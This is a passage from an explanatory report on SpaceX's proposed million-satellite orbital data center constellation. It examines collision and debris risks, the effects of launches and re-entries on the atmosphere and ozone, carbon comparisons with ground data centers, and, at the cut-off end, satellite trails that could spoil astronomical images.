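Data centers on the ground still face limits, though. SpaceX got around grid limits in Memphis with truck-mounted gas turbines, and it is trying to buy hundreds of homes near its data centers, partly because of noise complaints. Knuhtsen and colleagues find that more data center capacity is on the way than there is power to run it. Other companies may find it harder to build so fast, and opposition could grow with every new site. The argument for orbit would become much stronger in the 2030s if chips became plentiful, local governments stopped approving data centers and Starship was flying daily. All three would have to happen, and even then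 governments could start approving data centers again before SpaceX had launched a hundred thousand satellites.

Computing in orbit could also be worth a higher price for some jobs. Turyshev considers processing data from other satellites the most promising early use, because analyzing an image in orbit avoids sending all of it to the ground. BCG also lists handling government data that must not pass through foreign networks, and doing work that isn't urgent, such as translating documents in bulk. It expects orbital data centers to capture 10% to 15% of the AI data center market by 2040, or $240 billion to $320 billion a year. Most of that would have to come from non-urgent work. Ground data centers can also do this work, so it is unclear why customers would pay the premium BCG projects for doing it in orbit.

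### What investors made of it

Reactions after the FCC's approval were sharply divided. On December 1, Heffernan (2026) wrote in *One Million Satellites, 175 Gigawatts*, on an investment news site, that Starmind could carry 175 gigawatts of AI computing. That figure is based on a full constellation averaging 175 kilowatts per satellite, about 46% more than the 120 kilowatts listed on SpaceX's website. Canales forecast a pilot fleet at most in an article published the same day.

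Investors disagreed about the value of orbital computing before SpaceX went public. The finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued the company at over $500 billion less than its planned share price implied, while Dan Ives of the investment firm Wedbush expected space to become the natural home for AI computing over eight to ten years. Investors were also betting on Starlink, Starship and AI on the ground, so SpaceWar oversimplified when it described the $500 billion gap as the market's bet on orbital computing.

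The ground business has grown a lot since then. SpaceX's AI segment brought in $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than half of the company's $14.6 billion in revenue. SpaceX planned to spend $35 billion to $40 billion on capital projects in the fourth quarter, according to 金融界's *SpaceX(SPCX.US)Q3电话会* (2026), a Chinese report on the October earnings call. In August the company said that new spending on ground computing was paying for itself in less than a year. SpaceX can afford to experiment in orbit with those returns, but they give it little financial reason to send many of its chips there yet.

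## How great is the risk of collisions and debris?

The risk depends mostly on altitude. Dead satellites and debris below 600 km fall fairly quickly, but near 1,000 km, where up to half of Starmind would fly, they could stay in orbit for centuries. A July 2026 study found that the full constellation would produce an ever-growing cloud of debris even if nothing else were in orbit.

### How satellites avoid each other

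Radars and telescopes on the ground track objects in low orbit down to about 10 cm across. A US Space Force squadron catalogs them, predicts their paths and warns operators about close approaches, or conjunctions. Nobody knows an object's exact position, so operators rely on the probability of a collision. If it exceeds the operator's threshold, the satellite fires its thrusters. An early maneuver can be small, because changing a satellite's speed by one centimeter per second shifts it about 1.3 km along its path half a day later.

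The usual threshold for moving a satellite is a 1 in 10,000 chance of collision. SpaceX (2026) told the FCC in July that Starlink satellites now move at 3 in 10 million. *Averting 'Gravity'* (Gopalan and Honnappa, 2026) reports that the satellites plan these moves automatically and, by default, are responsible for getting out of the way.

Satellites can't dodge debris that is too small to track. About a million bullet-sized pieces are in orbit, according to Tomaswick's *Why Mega-Constellations Have a Hidden Space Junk Blind Spot* (2026). Objects in low orbit typically collide at about 10 km per second. At that speed, an aluminum ball one centimeter across has as much energy as a car at 35 km/h. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* (2026) warns that such pieces would puncture kilometer-wide orbital data centers, which would also be hard to steer away from larger ones. AI1,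 at about 70 meters, would be much easier to steer, but its large solar arrays would still take many small hits.

Most of those hits would only make holes. Engineers generally assume that a satellite shatters completely when an impact delivers at least 40 joules per gram of the satellite's mass. By that measure, a piece of about 2.4 kg hitting at 10 km per second would shatter a three-ton satellite. A much smaller piece could still destroy the computer or the propulsion system and leave the satellite drifting.

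### Why a larger fleet is harder to manage

If satellites moved independently, the number of close approaches would rise with the square of their number. Thiele, Heiland and colleagues (2025), in *An Orbital House of Cards*, used an equation borrowed from the physics of gases, which for a single shell comes to

close approaches per second = N² · A · v / (2V)

where N is the number of satellites and V is the volume they share. A is the area of a circle whose radius is the distance that counts as too close, and v is the typical speed at which satellites meet. The square comes from counting pairs. Eleven thousand satellites form about 60 million pairs, and a million form 500 billion.

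Starlink's avoidance maneuvers have increased quickly:

| Six months ending | Starlink avoidance maneuvers |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | 144,404 |
| November 2025 | 148,696 |
| May 2026 | 207,152 |

Starlink made more than three times as many collision-avoidance maneuvers in the year to May 2026 as in 2024, according to *Every SpaceX Starlink satellite has to dodge a collision almost weekly* (Pultarova, 2026). Over roughly the same period, it grew from about 6,000 satellites to 10,000. If maneuvers increase with the square of the number of satellites, that growth would multiply them by about 2.8, close to the reported increase. However, *Starlink performed 144,000 collision-avoidance maneuvers between December and May* (de Selding) points out that SpaceX had also lowered its threshold for maneuvering, which makes the trend hard to interpret.

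Each Starlink satellite now makes an average of about 42 maneuvers a year. At that rate, a million satellites would make 42 million a year, or more than one every second. If the total instead rose with the square of the fleet's size, it would reach about 4.3 billion a year, or about 12 a day for each satellite.

The higher figure is almost certainly too high. Satellites in one orbital plane follow each other along the same path, and SpaceX can arrange the planes so that its own satellites rarely come close. The ten objects that Starlink dodged most often between December and May all belonged to other operators. The lower figure is a better guide, but it assumes that Starmind would encounter other operators' satellites and debris as often as Starlink does. Satellites that operate near 800 km or pass through that region could need more maneuvers because tracked debris is densest there, and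 other companies' constellations are growing too.

Even after a satellite maneuvers to avoid a collision, some risk remains. Hugh Lewis, who studies space debris at the University of Birmingham, told Pultarova that each maneuver reduces the chance of a collision to about one in a million. At 42 million maneuvers a year, that would mean about 42 collisions a year. His figure is probably too high for SpaceX, whose satellites maneuver when the chance of a collision reaches 3 in 10 million. But even if the remaining risk were one in 10 million, Starmind would have about four collisions a year.

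### Why altitude matters

The air near 1,000 km is roughly a hundred times thinner than at 550 km, so a dead satellite takes far longer to come down from there. The first three figures below are SpaceX's. The last two are rough estimates for a dead Starmind satellite, based on average air density. They could easily be off by a factor of two because solar activity makes the upper atmosphere expand and contract.

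| Starting altitude | Satellite | Time to fall out of orbit |
|---|---|---|
| 462 km | Starlink | 0.8 years |
| 550 km | Starmind | 1.2 years |
| 585 km | Starmind | 1.9 years |
| 700 km | Starmind | about 10 years |
| 1,000 km | Starmind | about 250 years |

Starmind's satellites would be very light for their size, so the air would slow them more than most. A compact satellite can take several years to fall from 500 km and more than a thousand years from 1,000 km.

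Two events show how long debris can last. In 2007, China destroyed its Fengyun-1C satellite in a weapons test at an altitude between 800 and 1,000 km. About 2,100 of the more than 3,500 pieces were still in orbit in 2026, according to Gopalan and Honnappa. The space station had to dodge one of them in November 2024. In 2009, a dead Russian satellite hit a working Iridium communications satellite at about 790 km and produced more than 2,300 cataloged fragments, about 700 of which remain in orbit.

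With FCC approval granted in January, SpaceX is lowering its existing Starlink satellites from 525–535 km to 475–485 km, where there is less debris and failed satellites fall out of orbit sooner. For Starmind, however, the company wants to put at least 800,000 satellites above 600 km.

### How many satellites would fail?

Amazon's example of a 1% failure rate would leave 10,000 uncontrolled satellites. Starlink's record gives two other estimates:

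| Assumption | Dead satellites per million |
|---|---|
| 1% fail | 10,000 |
| 1.3% fail, the share recorded for all Starlinks launched | 13,000 |
| Recent rate at which Starlinks lost control, continued for five years | about 3,500 |

The 1.3% comes from Jonathan McDowell's records, cited in *Critical Sizes of Satellite Constellations* (Lewis, 2026). Lewis notes that relatively few of those failures affected a satellite's ability to maneuver or leave orbit, so 13,000 is probably too high. The last figure is based on the four disposal failures in SpaceX's July report, which covered about seven months. Four is a small number to extrapolate from, and SpaceX says it has removed the suspected parts from future designs.

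Such failures are a short-lived problem for Starlink. One of the four satellites re-entered after 22 days, and SpaceX expected another to come down in less than a year. But dead satellites would accumulate in Starmind's highest shells. If 500,000 satellites flew at altitudes near 1,000 km and 1% of each five-year generation failed there, about 50,000 would be drifting after 50 years, more than all the objects cataloged in orbit today.

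### The collision cascade

A collision can produce thousands of fragments, which can then hit other satellites and produce more. If collisions create debris faster than the atmosphere removes it, the result is a collision cascade, or Kessler syndrome. The European Space Agency warned in its 2026 report on the space environment that a cascade could eventually make some orbits too dangerous to use, according to *SpaceX's million-satellite plan sparks fears of collisions in space* (Greenwood, 2026).

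Thiele and colleagues say the process takes decades to centuries to develop. They say a single major collision would be very damaging, like the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, but would not end activity in orbit.

Their own measure, the CRASH Clock, covers a more immediate danger. It estimates how soon two tracked objects would come close enough to collide if every satellite stopped maneuvering, for example after a severe solar storm or a software failure. The researchers divided low orbit into shells one kilometer thick, counted the cataloged objects in each and applied the gas equation. They treated an approach as a possible collision if it was within 10 meters for two satellites or rocket stages, 5 meters for a satellite or rocket stage and a piece of debris, or 10 cm for two pieces of debris. They also simulated the objects' real orbits, and the number of close approaches was within a factor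 of two of the equation's result.

| Date | CRASH Clock |
|---|---|
| January 2018 | 164 days |
| January 2022 | 26 days |
| January 2024 | 6.8 days |
| June 2025 | 5.5 days |
| March 2026 | 3.0 days |
| May 2026 | 2.5 days |

The last figure comes from the latest version of the paper, and the others appear on the Outer Space Institute's *CRASH Clock* page. A value of 2.5 days means a 33% chance of a possible collision within 24 hours. It isn't a forecast, because satellites maneuver and passing within 10 meters doesn't guarantee an impact. With a stricter definition of a collision, the June 2025 value rises from 5.5 to 23 days.

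The same equation gives a much shorter time for Starmind. SpaceX's layout allows 249,750 satellites between 686 and 718 km. If SpaceX lost control of them and their orbits became random, two would pass within 10 meters of each other about every three and a half minutes. Their orderly arrangement would delay this, since orbits take time to drift out of place. But SpaceX would have to restore control quickly, while relying on similar software across the whole fleet.

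Gopalan and Honnappa modeled what happens when there is too much debris for satellites to process. In their model, the chance that a satellite fails to avoid a fragment is

α = α₀ + (1 − α₀) · q / (q + Q)

where α₀ is the failure rate when there is hardly any debris, q is the number of fragments and Q measures how many the avoidance system can handle. If α₀ is 5%, the failure rate reaches 52.5% when q equals Q.

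One study found that a crowded orbital shell can have two stable states, one with little debris and one with a lot. Once launches push the shell into the second state, returning to the earlier launch rate isn't enough to reverse the change. In the study's main example, operators would have to cut launches to 26% below the rate at the tipping point. Better collision avoidance lets the shell hold more satellites before it tips, but makes recovery harder. With the avoidance parameter α₀ at 0.5%, the necessary cut is 39%. Debris also builds up with a delay, so a shell could pass the tipping point while still looking safe.

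This simplified model uses illustrative numbers and doesn't predict when any real orbital shell would reach a tipping point. It also assumes that working satellites always avoid each other and dead satellites. Its most useful implication for Starmind is that a good safety record at one level of debris may not continue at a higher level.

### A study of Starmind itself

Lewis tested 14 constellations, including Starmind, which he modeled using the orbits in SpaceX's May letter, scaled to exactly one million satellites. For each altitude, he compared how quickly collisions would create fragments with how quickly the atmosphere would remove them. This gave him two thresholds: above the lower one, debris grows and then levels off, and above the higher one, which he calls the runaway threshold, it grows without limit.

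Starmind exceeded both. Lewis got the same result whether he used the mass and area of a current Starlink satellite or SpaceX's figures for Starmind, 3,000 kg and 800 square meters. In a related calculation for another company's data centers, he put the runaway threshold at an altitude of 700 km at 16,824 Starlink-type satellites. Starmind's layout would place more than 70,000 satellites in a 10 km slice around that altitude.

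Most of his assumptions favor SpaceX. He assumed that each constellation occupied an otherwise empty orbit, that every working satellite could maneuver and that this prevented 99% of breakups, and that only 1% of satellites failed. He also left out explosions and smaller debris. Under the same assumptions, a planned 100,000-satellite Starlink constellation exceeded only the lower limit and another with 15,000 satellites exceeded neither, so large constellations don't automatically fail his test.

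In the study, "without limit" means over an infinite time, and the result doesn't show whether serious damage would take 20 years or 500. SpaceX might also launch far fewer satellites or choose lower orbits. But the finding is a strong reason for the FCC to examine the combined risk before approving SpaceX's debris plan above 600 km, a decision it has deferred.

### SpaceX's answer

SpaceX told the FCC in March that it would use the same safety practices for Starmind as for Starlink. Satellites would start in low orbits, so that any that arrived faulty would fall quickly. Starlink satellites usually spend one to three days there on checks and then take 15 to 17 days to climb. SpaceX also publishes its satellites' predicted positions about once an hour, with uncertainty estimates, so that other operators can plan around them. Its debris-tracking system, Stargaze, uses its satellites to observe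 other objects, and SpaceX shares collision warnings for free.

The layout should also reduce the collision risk. SpaceX would choose the inclinations of Starmind's thin, stacked shells so that the orbital planes of neighboring shells swivel at the same rate and keep their spacing. It would also use "frozen" orbits, which keep nearly the same shape, leaving predictable gaps for rockets and other satellites to pass through.

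Independent experts accept much of this. Lewis told Pultarova that SpaceX was "doing an excellent job" of managing traffic. In his model, steering old satellites all the way down, as SpaceX does, produces less debris than leaving them to drift for up to five years. Thiele and colleagues think active management is the only apparent reason there has been no recent major collision between satellites.

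They don't accept that a good record with 10,000 satellites shows that a million would be safe. Lewis expects a working Starlink satellite to be in a collision despite the avoidance maneuvers. Thiele and colleagues also reject the argument behind SpaceX's 0.005% figure, that satellites are safe because they fill so little space.

Tommaso Sgobba, who directs the International Association for the Advancement of Space Safety, doubts the predictions. He told Pultarova that changes in the upper atmosphere make drag so hard to forecast that satellites are often "dodging ghosts". During a solar storm in May 2024, nearly half of all active satellites in low orbit maneuvered to hold their altitude. In such conditions, predicted positions can be off by several kilometers. Most of the error is usually along a satellite's path rather than in its altitude, so separate shells would still help.

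SpaceX's July report also shows how much the company depends on other people's data to avoid collisions. In 22 cases over six months, a Starlink satellite failed to reduce the risk of a collision to the target level. In 19 of them, predictions of the other object's path were poor or late, and in the other three the US government's data-sharing website was down. None of the 22 led to a reported collision, and the number is tiny compared with 207,152 maneuvers. At the same rate per satellite, a million satellites would have about 4,500 such cases a year.

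Regulators make the problem worse by judging satellites one at a time. Lewis points out they generally treat the risk of hitting a large object as zero while a satellite can maneuver. The FCC has traditionally allowed each satellite up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of such a collision over its time in orbit. A million satellites that only just met this limit could have 1,000 collisions, though SpaceX's should do far better. Tomaswick reports that Federico Toson, a researcher at the University of Padova, also considers regulators' safety calculation for crowded orbits fundamentally flawed. Sgobba wants companies to tell regulators before launch how many maneuvers they expect to make and whether their satellites carry enough fuel for them.

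### Satellites already nearby

The first Starmind satellites would fly just below Canadian ones, according to Boucher's (2026) article for the Canadian news site SpaceQ, *FCC clears SpaceX Starmind data centre satellites to fly*. Canada's three RADARSAT Constellation satellites monitor sea ice, floods and ships from an altitude of 592.7 km, according to MDA's *RADARSAT Constellation Mission* page. Starmind's lower shells would reach 585 km, less than 8 km below them.

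That gap is enough for satellites under control. If a Starmind satellite in those shells failed, drag would pull it down, away from RADARSAT. But a collision throws fragments in all directions, and a fragment from 585 km would need to gain only about 2 meters per second to reach RADARSAT's altitude on part of its orbit.

Satellites bound for the higher shells would also have to cross RADARSAT's altitude on the way up and on the way down. With 800,000 satellites above 600 km, each lasting five years, that would mean about 880 crossings a day. Depending on how fast the satellites climbed and descended, roughly 100 to 400 would be within a kilometer of RADARSAT's altitude at any moment, though spread around the whole planet.

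SpaceX would probably make most of the avoidance maneuvers. It says that, outside special agreements, other operators moved their satellites to avoid Starlink fewer than 20 times in the latest six months. But Canada's operators would still have to check far more warnings and trust SpaceX's predictions. They would also need to publish their maneuver plans early, because a RADARSAT maneuver that SpaceX didn't know about could put the satellite in the path of a SpaceX satellite that had just moved to avoid it.

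## What would the launches and re-entries do to the atmosphere?

A full Starmind constellation would leave more metal in the upper atmosphere than the main published models have assumed. Researchers have already measured spacecraft metals in the stratosphere, the layer from roughly 10 to 50 km up that holds most of the world's ozone. The effect of much larger amounts on ozone and temperature is uncertain, and one expected effect would worsen the Antarctic ozone hole while another would lessen it. Launches would add soot, water vapor and nitrogen oxides.

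### What a Starship launch emits

Starship burns liquid methane with liquid oxygen:

CH₄ + 2O₂ → CO₂ + 2H₂O

Each Starship launch uses about 1,030 tons of methane and 3,870 tons of oxygen, according to *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025), a study of the carbon footprint of computing in space. If all the methane burned completely, it would produce about 2,800 tons of carbon dioxide and 2,300 tons of water vapor. But complete combustion takes four tons of oxygen per ton of methane, and Starship carries less than 3.8, so some of the carbon leaves the engines as carbon monoxide and a little as soot.

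Carbon dioxide spreads through the whole atmosphere, so it does about the same harm wherever a rocket releases it. The 2,110 to 6,060 launches needed each year to maintain a million satellites would emit 6 to 17 million tons of it. All orbital launches in 2024 emitted roughly 0.4 million tons, or 0.04% of aviation's total, according to the online magazine Impakter. Starmind's launches would emit less than 2% as much carbon dioxide as aviation.

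Soot does much more harm high in the atmosphere than near the ground. Rain and wind remove it from the lower atmosphere within weeks, but in the stratosphere it can last up to three years, according to Pultarova's *SpaceX wants to put 1 million AI satellites in orbit* (2026). There it absorbs sunlight and heats the air around it. Ryan and colleagues calculated in 2022 that, ton for ton, rocket soot warms the atmosphere almost 500 times as much as soot from other sources.

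Starship's methane burns more cleanly than the kerosene in a Falcon 9, but Starship burns far more fuel. Eloise Marais, an atmospheric chemist at University College London, told Pultarova that the two rockets probably produce similar amounts of soot per launch.

Water vapor also lasts longer in the stratosphere, which is normally extremely dry. It traps heat there and helps ice clouds form over the poles. This effect looks modest for Starmind, whose launches would release 5 to 14 million tons of water a year, only part of it in the stratosphere. The Hunga undersea volcano put about 150 million tons there in 2022.

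A returning spacecraft heats the air so much that nitrogen and oxygen molecules split and recombine into nitrogen oxides, which can destroy ozone. Reusable vehicles such as SpaceX's Starship upper stage also produce nitrogen oxides on re-entry, even though recovering them avoids burning up their metal.

### Models of heavy launch traffic

In 2022, Maloney and colleagues at the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration modeled rockets emitting 10,000 tons of soot a year, about ten times what rockets emitted then. In their model, the stratosphere warmed by 0.5 to 2 °C and lost some of its ozone. Starmind's launches would emit 10,000 tons a year if each Starship produced between 1.7 and 4.7 tons of soot, which is less than 0.5% of the weight of its methane.

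*Near-future rocket launches could slow ozone recovery* (Revell et al., 2025) modeled 2,040 launches a year by many kinds of rocket. In the model, ozone fell by 0.29% worldwide and by 3.9% over Antarctica in spring. The worldwide loss is about a seventh of the roughly 2% loss that remains from chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which countries agreed to phase out under the 1987 Montreal Protocol. Much of the modeled loss came from chlorine in solid rocket fuel, which Starship doesn't use. But Starmind alone would need more launches than the study assumed for the whole world, and Starship is much larger than most rockets.

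In a November 2026 paper, Marais and her colleague Connor Barker estimated that Starmind would need at least 5,000 Starship launches a year, compared with about 330 orbital launches worldwide in 2025, according to Tangermann (2026) in *Putting One Million SpaceX Data Centers in Space*. Emissions from launches would rise more than 150-fold, and nitrogen oxides from re-entries would rise up to 150-fold.

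Ozone loss wouldn't necessarily rise in proportion to those increases in pollution. The nitrogen oxide estimate relies on earlier work on the Space Shuttle, and the paper leaves out metal pollution because SpaceX hasn't disclosed what its satellites will contain. *Tracking Rocket Launch and Spacecraft Re-entry Emissions Across the Space Age*, a conference abstract by Barker and Marais (2026), described plans to model the long-term effects of the industry's emissions on ozone and climate.

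### How a satellite becomes dust

A satellite re-enters at more than 7 km per second, compressing and heating the air in front of it until the satellite's aluminum melts. Most satellites break up at an altitude of around 80 km. Some of the metal comes off as droplets and some as vapor. The vapor reacts with oxygen and condenses into tiny particles of aluminum oxide, or alumina, which can take decades to sink through the atmosphere.

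Burning a satellite up completely, as SpaceX intends, protects people on the ground but leaves more metal in the air.

Scientists have traced metal from a single re-entry. In February 2025, a Falcon 9 upper stage came down out of control west of Ireland and crossed Europe. About 20 hours later, a laser instrument in Kühlungsborn, Germany, detected a thin layer of lithium 96 km up, at about ten times the previous concentration. Scientists used weather data to link it to the rocket's path about 1,600 km away, according to *A Satellite Disappears in the Sky. Its Metals Do Not* (Laurent, 2026). The findings didn't show that the lithium did any harm.

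Spacecraft metals have also reached the stratosphere. *Metals from spacecraft reentry in stratospheric aerosol particles* (Murphy et al., 2023) reports on sulfuric acid droplets that a research aircraft sampled there. About 10% of the larger droplets contained aluminum and other metals in proportions that matched spacecraft alloys.

*Space Sustainability* (2026), a review of the field, says that human-made objects now add as much aluminum to the atmosphere as meteoroids do. A European scientific report found in June 2026 that metals from satellite re-entries exceed the natural supply, according to Clubic's *Des chercheurs européens alertent vivement sur l'impact méconnu des satellites* (2026).

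### What the particles might do to ozone

Alumina can act as a catalyst for ozone loss. The stratosphere still contains chlorine from CFCs, most of it in compounds that don't attack ozone. On the surface of an alumina particle, these compounds can react and release chlorine gas, which sunlight splits into atoms that destroy ozone. The reaction doesn't consume the particle, so the process can repeat.

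The size of this effect is uncertain. Chlorine levels are slowly falling, and a coating of sulfuric acid might keep some alumina from reacting. Brown (2026), in *The world banned CFCs and put the ozone layer on a path*, calls the process credible but notes that model estimates of its size vary sharply.

In 2024, Ferreira and colleagues simulated the re-entry of a 250 kg satellite. They assumed it was 30% aluminum and found that it would produce about 30 kg of alumina. They estimated that satellites left 17 tons of alumina in the atmosphere in 2022 and that planned constellations could leave 360 tons a year. They warned of significant ozone loss but didn't calculate how much.

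In 2025, Maloney and colleagues modeled a much larger amount, 10,000 tons of alumina a year. In the model, temperatures in the middle and upper atmosphere changed by up to 1.5 °C, and the winds that circle Antarctica weakened by about 10%. These changes led to "a weaker springtime ozone hole", according to a passage quoted in *The Cost and Network Limits of Space-Based AI Compute* (2026).

The ozone hole weakens because a warmer polar stratosphere has fewer of the ice clouds that help chlorine destroy ozone. But this benefit came from changes in heat and wind, and chlorine reactions on the alumina itself would work against it, so the result doesn't show that re-entries would be good for the ozone layer.

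Even less is known about other metals. *Space Sustainability* notes that chromium, nickel and copper are known catalysts, but that scientists have barely studied how they behave in the cold, dry stratosphere. Computers contain a lot of copper, so this gap matters for orbital data centers.

### How much metal Starmind would add

If each satellite lasts five years, a full constellation of one million would retire 200,000 a year. At 2.1 to 3 tons each, those satellites would weigh 420,000 to 600,000 tons in total. That is 35 to 50 times the roughly 12,000 tons that meteoroids bring into the atmosphere each year, though estimates of the meteoroid mass vary widely.

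The difference is far greater for aluminum, which makes up only about 1% of meteoroids. If Starmind's satellites were 30% aluminum, they would carry more than a thousand times as much aluminum as meteoroids do.

As many as 160,000 of the satellites retired each year could go into disposal orbits if the FCC grants SpaceX's deferred request. The other 40,000 or so would burn up either way, according to *SpaceX’s orbital data centers would create a new category of e-waste*. Using disposal orbits would reduce air pollution but leave more dead satellites in space.

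The table shows estimates of how much alumina Starmind would produce each year. The low figures use the lighter satellite and Ferreira's ratio, in which alumina equals 12% of a satellite's mass. The high figures use the heavier satellite and assume that all its aluminum becomes alumina. Including the oxygen the aluminum gains, that alumina would equal 57% of the satellite's mass.

| Case | Alumina per year |
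|---|---|
| Re-entries in 2022, Ferreira's estimate | 17 tons |
| Planned constellations, Ferreira's estimate | 360 tons |
| Maloney's 2025 model | 10,000 tons |
| Starmind with 10,000 satellites | 500–3,400 tons |
| Full Starmind, 40,000 satellites burning up a year | 10,000–68,000 tons |
| Full Starmind, 200,000 satellites burning up a year | 50,000–340,000 tons |

If all its satellites burned up, a full constellation would produce 5 to 34 times as much alumina as Maloney's group modeled. Even if most of them went to disposal orbits, it would produce at least the modeled amount. Astronomers calculated that a million satellites could leave a billion kilograms of alumina, or one ton per satellite, according to Futurism's *Crash and Burn*. That would be 200,000 tons a year, which is within the 5-to-34-fold range.

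Scientists would need to run the models again with Starmind's numbers, rather than multiply the modeled effects by 34. When the air contains more particles, they collide and clump together more often, and larger clumps fall faster. But more particles could change winds and temperatures in ways that fewer don't.

A fleet of 10,000 satellites, a more plausible size for the next decade or so, would stay within the modeled range but still produce more alumina than Ferreira's group expected from all the constellations it considered.

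### SpaceX's replies

In its March filing, SpaceX acknowledged that scientists don't fully understand how satellites burn up, but argued that the FCC and the courts had already dealt with the concern about alumina. In the 2022 Starlink approval that the D.C. Circuit upheld, the FCC relied partly on two European Space Agency studies that found the effect of re-entries negligible compared with other human activities.

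SpaceX also cited a 2022 report by the Government Accountability Office, which found that rocket launches at the time affected total stratospheric ozone by much less than 0.1%. Both findings may have been right for the traffic they covered, but they are weak evidence about the effects of a system that would need thousands of Starship launches and up to 200,000 re-entries a year.

SpaceX's promise to deploy in phases and adjust is more useful. The company is also working on ways to time re-entries so that scientists can observe them. This could provide measurements that researchers badly need, because most satellites re-enter where no instruments are in place to observe them.

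SpaceX hasn't said what result would make it slow down, and no US agency has reviewed the pollution from Starmind's re-entries. SpaceX will have to count re-entries in its twice-yearly reports to the FCC, according to GeekRadar, but scientists would also need to know the satellites' mass and materials to convert that count into tons of metal.

### Would orbital computing still save carbon?

To support its claim that orbital computing would cut emissions, SpaceX argued that reusing Starship would lower the carbon cost of launching each ton. Published studies disagree about whether orbit would save carbon:

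| Study | What it compares | Result | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Tether-Based Architecture for Solar-Powered Orbital AI Data Centers* | A 10 kg, 2-kilowatt computer in orbit and one on gas-fired power | Orbit emits about a tenth as much over five years, or less | Making propellant, methane leaks, water vapor high up |
| *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* | Ordinary computing in orbit and on the ground | Orbit emits up to ten times as much | Alumina |

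The first study assumes hardware weighing 5 kg per kilowatt, while AI1 would weigh 18 to 25 kg per kilowatt. It calculates that launching its small computer on Starship would emit about 330 kg of carbon dioxide, while running the same computer on gas-fired power for a year would emit roughly 8,000 kg.

The second study includes nitrogen oxides from re-entry, which add about 50% to a Falcon 9's launch emissions. But *Orbital AI Computing* (Sarwar, Jiang and Chen, 2026) points out that the study models generic data center equipment rather than AI chips, which have a different balance of power, weight and performance.

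A rough calculation shows why Starmind's effect on the atmosphere depends so much on pollution at high altitude. A million AI1 satellites would use 1,050 terawatt-hours of electricity a year. Generating that electricity from gas instead would emit about 525 million tons of carbon dioxide a year, at half a kilogram per kilowatt-hour.

| Source | Emissions per year |
|---|---|
| Gas-fired electricity for the same computing | about 525 million tons of CO₂ |
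| Carbon dioxide from burning Starship's methane | 6–17 million tons of CO₂ |
| Starship launches, counted at 76,000 tons each | 160–460 million tons of CO₂ equivalent |

The last row uses a figure from Pultarova's article that is about 27 times the carbon dioxide in the exhaust, so it must include other pollutants or earlier stages such as making the fuel. Converting soot into a carbon dioxide equivalent is also difficult, because soot warms the air for a few years and carbon dioxide for centuries.

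If only the carbon dioxide in rocket exhaust is counted, Starmind would emit 97% to 99% less than gas-fired data centers. If each launch is counted as 76,000 tons of emissions, the reduction falls to between 12% and 70%. A data center on the ground would then emit less than the most favorable Starmind case if its electricity emitted less than about 0.15 kg per kilowatt-hour, as nuclear, wind and solar power do. These figures exclude emissions from making the satellites and the effects of alumina.

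Starmind would save carbon only if it replaced data centers that would otherwise run on fossil fuel. SpaceX is expanding its computing on the ground while planning more in orbit. If it keeps doing both, emissions from the launches will add to those from its ground data centers.

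## What would a million satellites do to astronomy and the night sky?

A full Starmind constellation would leave several satellite trails in most long telescope exposures for much of the night, even if every satellite were too faint to see with the naked eye. If the satellites were two or three times brighter than the naked-eye limit, one of the world's most important new telescopes would lose a large share of its images.

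Most of the detailed evidence comes from *Large or bright satellite constellations* (Hainaut 2026), a peer-reviewed study in *Astronomy & Astrophysics* that simulated the effects of several planned constellations, including SpaceX's. Olivier Hainaut is an astronomer at the European Southern Observatory (ESO), an intergovernmental organization that runs large telescopes in Chile's Atacama Desert.

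### Streaks and magnitudes

A telescope photographs faint objects by following the stars across the sky and collecting light for seconds or minutes. A satellite moves much faster than the stars, so the sunlight it reflects leaves a bright streak in the image that hides whatever is behind it.

Astronomers measure brightness in magnitudes:

m = −2.5 · log₁₀(F/F₀)

where F is the light received from an object and F₀ is the light received from the star Vega. Because of the minus sign, brighter objects have lower magnitudes. A difference of one magnitude is a factor of about 2.5 in brightness, and five magnitudes is a factor of 100.

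| Object | Magnitude |
|---|---|
| Full Moon | −12.7 |
| Venus, near its brightest | about −4.3 |
| Vega | 0 |
| Faintest star visible to the naked eye in perfect conditions | about 7 |
| Faintest object an ESO camera detects in five minutes | about 25.8 |

A magnitude 7 satellite is about 30 million times as bright as the faintest object in the table, but its speed reduces the damage. At an altitude of 550 km, a satellite passing overhead crosses about 0.8 degrees of sky per second, so its light falls on any star-sized spot in the image for only about a third of a millisecond. In a five-minute exposure, its trail would still be almost 40 times as bright as the faintest objects.

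A satellite looks fainter from farther away, so astronomers compare satellites by the magnitude they would have at a distance of 550 km. The International Astronomical Union (IAU), the worldwide organization of professional astronomers, recommends that satellites be fainter than magnitude 7 at that distance. This limit keeps them invisible to the naked eye and protects the most sensitive cameras.

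### Why satellites shine after dark

A satellite can be in sunlight while the ground below it is dark, because it is high enough to see over the Earth's edge. A satellite directly overhead enters the Earth's shadow when the Sun is an angle δ below the horizon, where

cos δ = R/(R + h)

The sky is fully dark once the Sun is 18 degrees below the horizon. A satellite overhead stays sunlit until the Sun is 23 degrees below the horizon if it orbits at 550 km, 26 degrees at 700 km and 30 degrees at 1,000 km. Satellites lower in the sky, on the Sun's side, stay lit much longer. At 1,000 km, the last ones go dark only when the Sun is about 60 degrees below the horizon, which is lower than it gets on any summer night at ESO's Paranal Observatory.

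Starmind's dawn-dusk satellites would stay above the line between day and night, so they would be in sunlight nearly all the time, but most people would see them only around sunrise and sunset. Nearly 80,000 satellites could be above the horizon at once when this ring of satellites passed overhead, near 6 a.m. and 6 p.m. solar time. At Paranal, most of them would be out of view by the time the sky was fully dark. In northern Europe, where summer twilight can last all night, they could stay in view until morning.

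The other half of the constellation, in orbits tilted about 30 degrees to the equator, would cause more trouble in the dark hours. Satellites in a tilted orbit spend much of their time near its northern and southern limits, so between 28 and 30 degrees north and south, these would be about seven times as dense as if they were spread evenly around the globe. The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile, at 30.2 degrees south, and the large telescopes on La Palma in the Canary Islands, at 28.8 degrees north, are in or near those bands. From London, these satellites would never rise more than about 10 degrees above the southern horizon.

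### What Hainaut simulated

Hainaut modeled one million SpaceX satellites at altitudes between 400 and 1,000 km. He first assumed they would meet the IAU's magnitude limit of 7, which he thought might be optimistic because orbital data centers need large solar panels and radiators. He then repeated the calculation for magnitudes 6 and 5.

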